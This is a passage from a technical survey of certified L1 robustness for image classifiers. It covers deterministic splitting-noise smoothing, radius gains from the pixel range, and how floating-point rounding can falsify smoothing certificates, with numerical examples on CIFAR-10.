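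The theorem starts from the Gaussian logits, so it doesn't cover the error from treating the network as linear. That error is likely to be large here, because certifying an L1 radius of 3 with uniform noise requires λ above 3, and the noise can then move every pixel value by more than three times its full range.

The proof also has a gap. It uses a Dirichlet distribution with the same mean and covariances as a simplified version of the Gaussian model. A Dirichlet distribution for K classes has only K parameters, which is too few to match the mean and all the covariances in general. The algorithm also computes these parameters with a different formula.

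Even if the theorem held as stated, the method wouldn't use it to correct the radius. The lower bound on p accounts for the random error from drawing finitely many Dirichlet samples. Drawing more samples reduces that error but doesn't show whether the Dirichlet distribution matches the network's real votes. A valid certificate would also need to subtract the largest possible approximation error from p.

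If two distributions have a KL divergence of 0.02, for example, the probabilities they assign to an event can differ by up to 0.1. If the approximation gave p = 0.99, the true value could then be as low as 0.89. For Laplace noise with a standard deviation of 1, this would reduce the certified radius from 2.77 to 1.07. The theorem gives no numerical value for its constant, so users can't calculate this correction.

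The L1 results have less theoretical support than the L2 results. Lin and colleagues develop their analysis for Gaussian noise, present the L1 experiments as an extension, and leave the theory for other kinds of noise to future work. The approximation of the logits uses only the covariance of the noise, so Laplace and uniform noise with the same standard deviation give the same estimate of p. Yang and colleagues found that real networks can respond very differently to the two.

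Lin and colleagues' own comparisons suggest that the approximation greatly overestimates p. Without noise training, ordinary smoothing certified only 10% to 13% of CIFAR-10 images at an L1 radius of 0.5, about as many as a classifier that always gives the same answer.

The L2 results allow a more direct check because both methods used Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. With ordinary smoothing, the correct class received more than half the votes on only 8.4% of images. Laplace-Bridged Smoothing certified 75.2% of images at an L2 radius of 1, which requires p to be at least 0.977. If both methods used the same network, as the experimental setup implies, their results contradict each other on at least two thirds of the test images. The direct votes are more reliable, because 100,000 of them measure p to within a fraction of a percentage point.

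Noise training raised ordinary smoothing's share at radius zero from 8.4% to 63.4%, but slightly lowered the certified accuracy reported for Laplace-Bridged Smoothing. Lin and colleagues explain that noise training makes the logits vary more, which makes the approximation more conservative. But an estimate that falls when the real votes improve so much is not a reliable lower bound.

The reported radii are no more reliable as guarantees for the original network. The method takes its predicted class from a single run on the unaltered image, so its predictions probably share most of the original network's weaknesses. Shirian and colleagues' attacks fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 network on 96% of images with an L1 budget of 4, so a similar network is unlikely to resist every L1 change of up to 3 on 81% of images.

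## L1 lower bounds without sampling, and bounds that use the pixel range

The smoothing certificates in the previous section have two weaknesses. They estimate the vote from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, and they guard against perturbations that would push pixels outside their valid range. A 2021 method addresses the first weakness by counting every vote exactly, which takes about 3,100 runs of the network at the method's highest noise level. It raised the share of CIFAR-10 images certified at an L1 radius of 4 from 27.1% to 36.5%. Formulas from 2023 address the second by taking the pixel range into account, which gives larger radii without changing the classifier or the noise.

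### Splitting noise

Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness*, add nothing to the pixels. For each pixel value, they draw a random threshold between 0 and 2λ and cut the range from 0 to 1 at that point. They then replace the value with the middle of the piece that contains it. A pixel value of 0.25 could change as follows:

- With a threshold of 0.6, the value lies in the piece from 0 to 0.6, so the network receives 0.3.
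- With a threshold of 0.1, it lies in the piece from 0.1 to 1, so the network receives 0.55.
- With a threshold above 1, there is no cut, and the network receives 0.5 whatever the original value was.

These examples assume that λ is at least 0.5. For a smaller λ, the method makes additional cuts at intervals of 2λ.

The smoothed score of a class is the network's average output for that class over all the thresholds, where each output lies between 0 and 1. The proof that a perturbation δ can't change this score much has four steps:

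1. The threshold for pixel value i falls between the original and altered values with probability |δᵢ|/2λ.
2. If no threshold falls between any original value and its altered version, the network receives the same input for both images and gives the same output.
3. The probability that at least one threshold does so is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, which is ‖δ‖₁/2λ. This is the union bound.
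4. The output can differ only in those cases, and by at most 1, so the score changes by at most ‖δ‖₁/2λ.

An attack can lower the top class's score by this amount and raise the runner-up's by the same amount. If the two scores are p₁ and p₂, the prediction is therefore safe within an L1 radius of

R = λ(p₁ − p₂).

The smoothed score has an L1 Lipschitz constant of 1/2λ for any network. Brau and colleagues similarly state that the Gaussian-smoothed score, after a fixed rescaling, has an L2 Lipschitz constant of 1/σ, which depends only on the noise.

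### One random number instead of thousands

The union bound holds even if the thresholds depend on each other. Suppose λ = 1 and an attacker changes two pixel values by 0.2 each. Each threshold then has a 10% chance of separating the original value from the altered one, so the union bound is 20%. The actual probability that at least one threshold does this is 19% if the thresholds are independent, 20% if they never do it together, and 10% if they always do.

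Levine and Feizi use this freedom to remove the randomness. They place every threshold halfway between two neighbouring grey levels, which leaves 2λ × 255 possible positions. Trying every combination of independent thresholds would take (2λ × 255)ᵈ runs of the network, which is impossible for real images. They instead choose a single base threshold and give each pixel value a fixed offset vᵢ:

sᵢ = (s_base + vᵢ) mod 2λ

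"Mod 2λ" means a threshold that passes 2λ starts again from 0. As the base threshold moves through all its positions, every other threshold also takes each position exactly once. This leaves only 2λ × 255 cases, and the classifier can try them all.

The following example uses images with three pixels, grey levels 0.2 apart and 2λ = 1, so there are five cases. The offsets are 0, 0.6 and 0.2. The L1 distance between the original image, (0.2, 0.6, 1.0), and the altered image, (0.4, 0.6, 0.8), is 0.4.

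| Thresholds | Input from the original | Input from the altered image | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.7, 0.3 | 0.55, 0.35, 0.65 | 0.55, 0.35, 0.65 | yes |
| 0.3, 0.9, 0.5 | 0.15, 0.45, 0.75 | 0.65, 0.45, 0.75 | no |
| 0.5, 0.1, 0.7 | 0.25, 0.55, 0.85 | 0.25, 0.55, 0.85 | yes |
| 0.7, 0.3, 0.9 | 0.35, 0.65, 0.95 | 0.35, 0.65, 0.45 | no |
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.45, 0.75, 0.55 | 0.45, 0.75, 0.55 | yes |

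The network receives different inputs in two of the five cases, so the attack can change at most 40% of the votes, the same limit that the proof gives.

At the highest noise level that Levine and Feizi tested, λ is 6.06 and the number of cases is 3,091. Using the same threshold for every pixel value would also be valid, but it would make a poor classifier because the threshold would be above 1 in about 92% of the cases, and the network would then receive a uniformly grey image. The offsets prevent this by spreading the thresholds out. Levine and Feizi generate the offsets pseudorandomly before training and reuse them for every image. Two other sets of offsets changed the best certified accuracy at each radius by no more than 0.65 percentage points.

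### Why added noise needs independence

Uniform noise can also be added by drawing one random number and adding it to every pixel value. Levine and Feizi use a two-pixel example to show that the certificate then fails. In their example, λ = 0.5, and the network outputs 1 if the first pixel exceeds the second by more than 0.4, and 0 otherwise.

The two pixels differ by 0.6 in the image (0.8, 0.2) and by 0.2 in the image (0.6, 0.4). Adding the same amount to both pixels leaves these differences unchanged, so the smoothed score is 1 for the first image and 0 for the second. The images are 0.4 apart in L1, so the certificate for uniform noise would limit the change in score to 0.4.

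With independent noise, the noisy copies of each image fill a square, and the certificate relies on the overlap between the two squares. Shared noise puts each image's copies on a diagonal line, and the two lines don't meet. Splitting noise avoids this problem because a threshold shared by both pixels separates the two images only when it falls between 0.2 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 0.8, which happens 40% of the time.

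### Certified accuracy and speed

Levine and Feizi trained new networks with both kinds of noise, following Yang and colleagues' setup as closely as they could. The table shows certified accuracy on the full CIFAR-10 test set. For each radius, they chose the best of 15 noise levels.

| Noise and training | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 | Radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 58.4% | 43.2% | 26.0% | 17.1% |
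| Uniform, stability training | 60.4% | 47.1% | 38.6% | 27.1% |
| Splitting | 63.1% | 51.3% | 42.7% | 33.6% |
| Splitting, stability training | 61.0% | 49.4% | 42.7% | 36.5% |

Splitting noise was better at every radius, and its lead grew from 2.7 points at a radius of 1 to 9.4 points at a radius of 4. It also did better at radii of 3 and 4 than the uniform-noise networks that Yang and colleagues pre-trained on extra images. Stability training helped splitting noise only at the larger radii. Splitting noise also certified more images on ImageNet at all three noise levels tested.

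Large radii still reduce accuracy on unaltered images. The network with the best result at a radius of 4 classified only 55% of them correctly. The certified radius also can't exceed λ, so no image could have a certified radius above 6.06, about half the usual attack budget of 12.

Unlike the sampled certificates, these certificates hold with certainty. At the highest noise level, certifying an image took 0.41 seconds on average, compared with 13.44 seconds for uniform noise. This 33-fold speed-up is close to the reduction in network runs, from 100,000 to 3,091. Lower noise needs fewer runs, about 440 at a standard deviation of 0.5.

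In 2022, Levine and Feizi described the method as the only deterministic certificate for an Lp norm that worked at the scale of ImageNet. Later comparisons sometimes omit it. For example, Lin and colleagues compare their 2026 method on CIFAR-10 with Laplace and uniform noise but not with splitting noise.

### Exact votes and easier noise

Splitting noise could do better because it counts the votes exactly or because its images are easier to classify. To separate the two effects, Levine and Feizi also tested a version with independent thresholds, which uses the new noise but estimates the votes from 100,000 samples, as the old method does.

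At moderate noise levels, the version with independent thresholds performed about as well as uniform noise, and the deterministic version beat both, mostly because of exact counting. At high noise levels, the largest gap was between uniform noise and the version with independent thresholds, so easier noise mattered more than exact counting. At the lowest noise level, the three methods were close, and uniform noise with stability training was slightly ahead.

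Sampling error can't explain much of the gain from exact counting. At λ = 6.06, sampling error reduces the radius by only 0.04 for a class with 90% of the votes. Knowing the runner-up's score probably matters more, because the sampling procedure treats all the other classes as one. If the top class has 60% of the votes and the runner-up has 15%, the sampling procedure certifies a radius of 1.2, while the exact method certifies 2.7. The exact method can also certify images whose top class gets less than half the votes. A sampling method could recover much of this difference by estimating the scores of both the top class and the runner-up.

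The comparison is imperfect because the deterministic networks also trained on images made with linked thresholds rather than independent ones. Those images may be slightly easier or harder to classify.

The second effect comes from how each method hides a pixel. At λ = 6.06, a threshold lands inside the pixel range only 8% of the time, so on average about 250 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image carry information. Splitting noise sets the others to exactly 0.5. Uniform noise hides the same share of values, but the hidden ones can end up anywhere between −5.06 and 6.06, so the network has to learn that every number in this range is meaningless.

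A fixed formula converts a pixel with uniform noise into one with splitting noise, so independent splitting noise is equivalent to uniform noise followed by one extra layer. A network could in principle learn this layer, so the advantage of splitting noise lies in training, not in the amount of information. Levine and Feizi tried putting a trained denoiser in front of the uniform-noise networks. None of the three ways they trained it closed the gap at high noise levels, perhaps because the denoiser had the same difficulty in training.

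### Why thresholds fit the L1 distance

The proof adds up one probability per pixel value, each proportional to the size of the change in that value, so the sum is the L1 distance divided by 2λ. Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional ℓp Threat Models*, obtain certificates for other distances by making the probability depend differently on the size of the change.

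They vary the spacing between cuts at random. Closely spaced cuts separate even similar values, while widely spaced ones separate only values that are far apart. Mixing the two makes the probability of separation rise quickly for small changes and more slowly for large ones. With the right mixture, this probability is proportional to |δᵢ|ᵖ for any p between 0 and 1, and the certificate limits the sum of these terms. For p = ½, a change of 0.25 counts as 0.5 and a change of 1 counts as 1, so one large change counts for less than several small ones with the same total, whereas L1 counts them equally. Setting p = 1 gives the L1 method.

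The same approach can't give a certificate based on the sum of squared changes, which L2 would need. A threshold that separates 0 from 0.4 must lie either between 0 and 0.2 or between 0.2 and 0.4. So the probability that a threshold separates two values 0.4 apart is at most twice the probability for values 0.2 apart, but squaring would require it to be four times as large. L1 is the limiting case, in which doubling the change exactly doubles the probability.

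### Larger radii from the pixel range

The radius formulas in the previous section also cover perturbations that push pixel values outside the valid range. In *Improving L1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints* (2023), Voráček and Hein derived formulas that exclude these perturbations. They report significantly larger certified L1 radii. Because the formulas change only how the radius is computed from the votes, they also apply to already trained classifiers.

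A simple calculation with uniform noise, separate from Voráček and Hein's own formulas, shows why using the pixel range gives a larger radius. The worst attack would otherwise put the whole change on one value, but each value can change by at most 1 within the range, so the attack has to spread across several values. After k values have changed by 1, the vote has dropped by at most 1 − (1 − 1/(2λ))ᵏ. Each change lowers the vote by less than the one before, because their effects overlap.

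Using the pixel range raises the certified radius from 1.39 to 1.54 at λ = 1.73 and p = 0.9. The next table gives the radii for λ = 6.06.

| Vote for the correct class | Radius, no pixel range | Radius with the pixel range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.21 | 1.23 |
| 0.75 | 3.03 | 3.35 |
| 0.9 | 4.85 | 5.94 |
| 0.99 | 5.94 | 7.83 |
| 1 | 6.06 | 8.05 |

The gain is largest for confident predictions and almost disappears near a tie. Pixels in the middle of their range can change by only about 0.5, which increases the radius slightly more. But even if the attacker had to spread the change over all the pixels, the radius at p = 0.9 would rise only to 6.19. Even with a unanimous vote, certifying a radius of 12 would require λ of at least 8.9, compared with 12 without using the pixel range. A λ of 8.9 is still far more noise than Levine and Feizi tested.

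This gain depends on independent noise, so the deterministic splitting method can't achieve all of it. In the three-pixel example, the two changes affected different cases and together changed 40% of the inputs. With independent thresholds, they would have changed 36%. A CIFAR-10 image has thousands of pixel values with different offsets, so an attacker can usually find a few whose effects don't overlap. The union bound is then nearly exact, even for valid images.

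Exact counting therefore helps most on images where the votes outside the top class are divided among several classes, while the pixel range helps most where nearly all the votes go to one class. For a class with 90% of the votes at λ = 6.06, the deterministic method can certify an L1 radius of at most 5.45, compared with 5.94 for uniform noise with the pixel range.

### The pixel range in bounds from the weights

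Bounds computed from a network's weights can also use the pixel range. The last step of Fast-Lin and CROWN assumes that the attacker can change the most influential pixel by the whole L1 budget. Replacing this assumption with the greedy attack, which keeps each pixel within its range, gives a bound that is at least as tight.

In the four-pixel linear classifier from the first section, this raises the certified radius from 0.4 to 1.0 and closes the gap. In a deep network, the errors from replacing ReLUs with lines would remain.

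Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen apply this idea to attacks that change at most t pixels. Their 2025 method passes linear bounds through the network and computes them exactly over the smallest convex set that contains all such attacks. For an image whose pixels are all 0.5, the same calculation gives an L1 certificate of radius t/2.

### When rounding breaks a certificate

Smoothing proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers store most numbers with only about 7 or 16 significant digits. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) shows that rounding can make a certificate false. Its examples use Gaussian noise and the L2 distance, but they also matter for L1 because a Gaussian certificate holds for L1 at the same radius.

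The simplest example has one pixel and a classifier that stores a fixed number a. Given an input x, the classifier subtracts a, adds it back, and outputs 1 if the result equals x. In exact arithmetic, the output would always be 1. On a computer, rounding often changes the last digits, unless x was produced by adding noise to a. The test therefore detects whether a noisy pixel value came from a.

For a = 210/255, the classifier output 1 on all 100,000 noisy copies of a, but on only 46% of the noisy copies of a black pixel. The standard procedure, with a simple statistical bound, certified a radius of 1.26 around a. The black pixel is within that radius, at a distance of 0.82, but the smoothed classifier gives it the other class. With one pixel, the L1 and L2 distances are equal, so the certificate is false for L1 as well.

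The problem is worse for images because a classifier can run the test on every pixel value. Voráček and Hein built such a classifier with a certified radius of 3.8 around each CIFAR-10 test image. They then brightened 512 randomly chosen values by one grey level, which reduced the vote from nearly 100% to 20% or less. This perturbation has an L2 distance of 0.09 and an L1 distance of 2.0, both below 3.8, so it violates the certificate under both norms.

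The proof fails because it relies on two nearby images sharing many of their noisy copies. Rounding may prevent as few as 1% of the noisy values from matching for a single pixel value. Across half the values in a CIFAR-10 image (1,536 values), the chance that all of them match is then 0.99¹⁵³⁶, or about 2 in 10 million.

Voráček and Hein found no sign that ordinary networks exploit this effect. They worry more about deliberate cheating. A company that knew the test images could build a classifier that behaves normally on other inputs but receives false certificates on the test set. The checks this requires need only linear layers and ReLUs, so the network's architecture wouldn't look unusual.

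Their repair rounds every noisy pixel to a whole grey level before the network receives it. The noisy values then come from a short list of integers, so the program can draw them directly instead of adding noise to the image. It computes each integer's probability in advance to high precision, then uses a random 64-bit whole number to select one of the integers. This leaves no rounding error that could reveal the original image.

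With this method, the one-pixel example received a certified radius of 0.6, below 0.82. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy differed from the standard method's by at most 0.4 percentage points in the main comparison, and the average time per image rose from 9.82 to 9.87 seconds. The time stays this low only if the program reuses the same noise for every image. Drawing new noise for each image took 31.7 seconds.

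The same fix should work for Laplace and uniform noise, since it only needs the probabilities of the rounded values. Rounding errors are less of a problem for other kinds of certificate. Voráček and Hein expect these errors to stay very small in networks with a low Lipschitz constant. Exact solvers have produced false certificates because of rounding, but their designers can correct for it.

The deterministic splitting method avoids this problem. It compares whole grey levels with thresholds halfway between them, so rounding can't change the result of a comparison. If no threshold separates two images, the network receives exactly the same numbers for both, and the proof relies only on identical inputs giving identical outputs.
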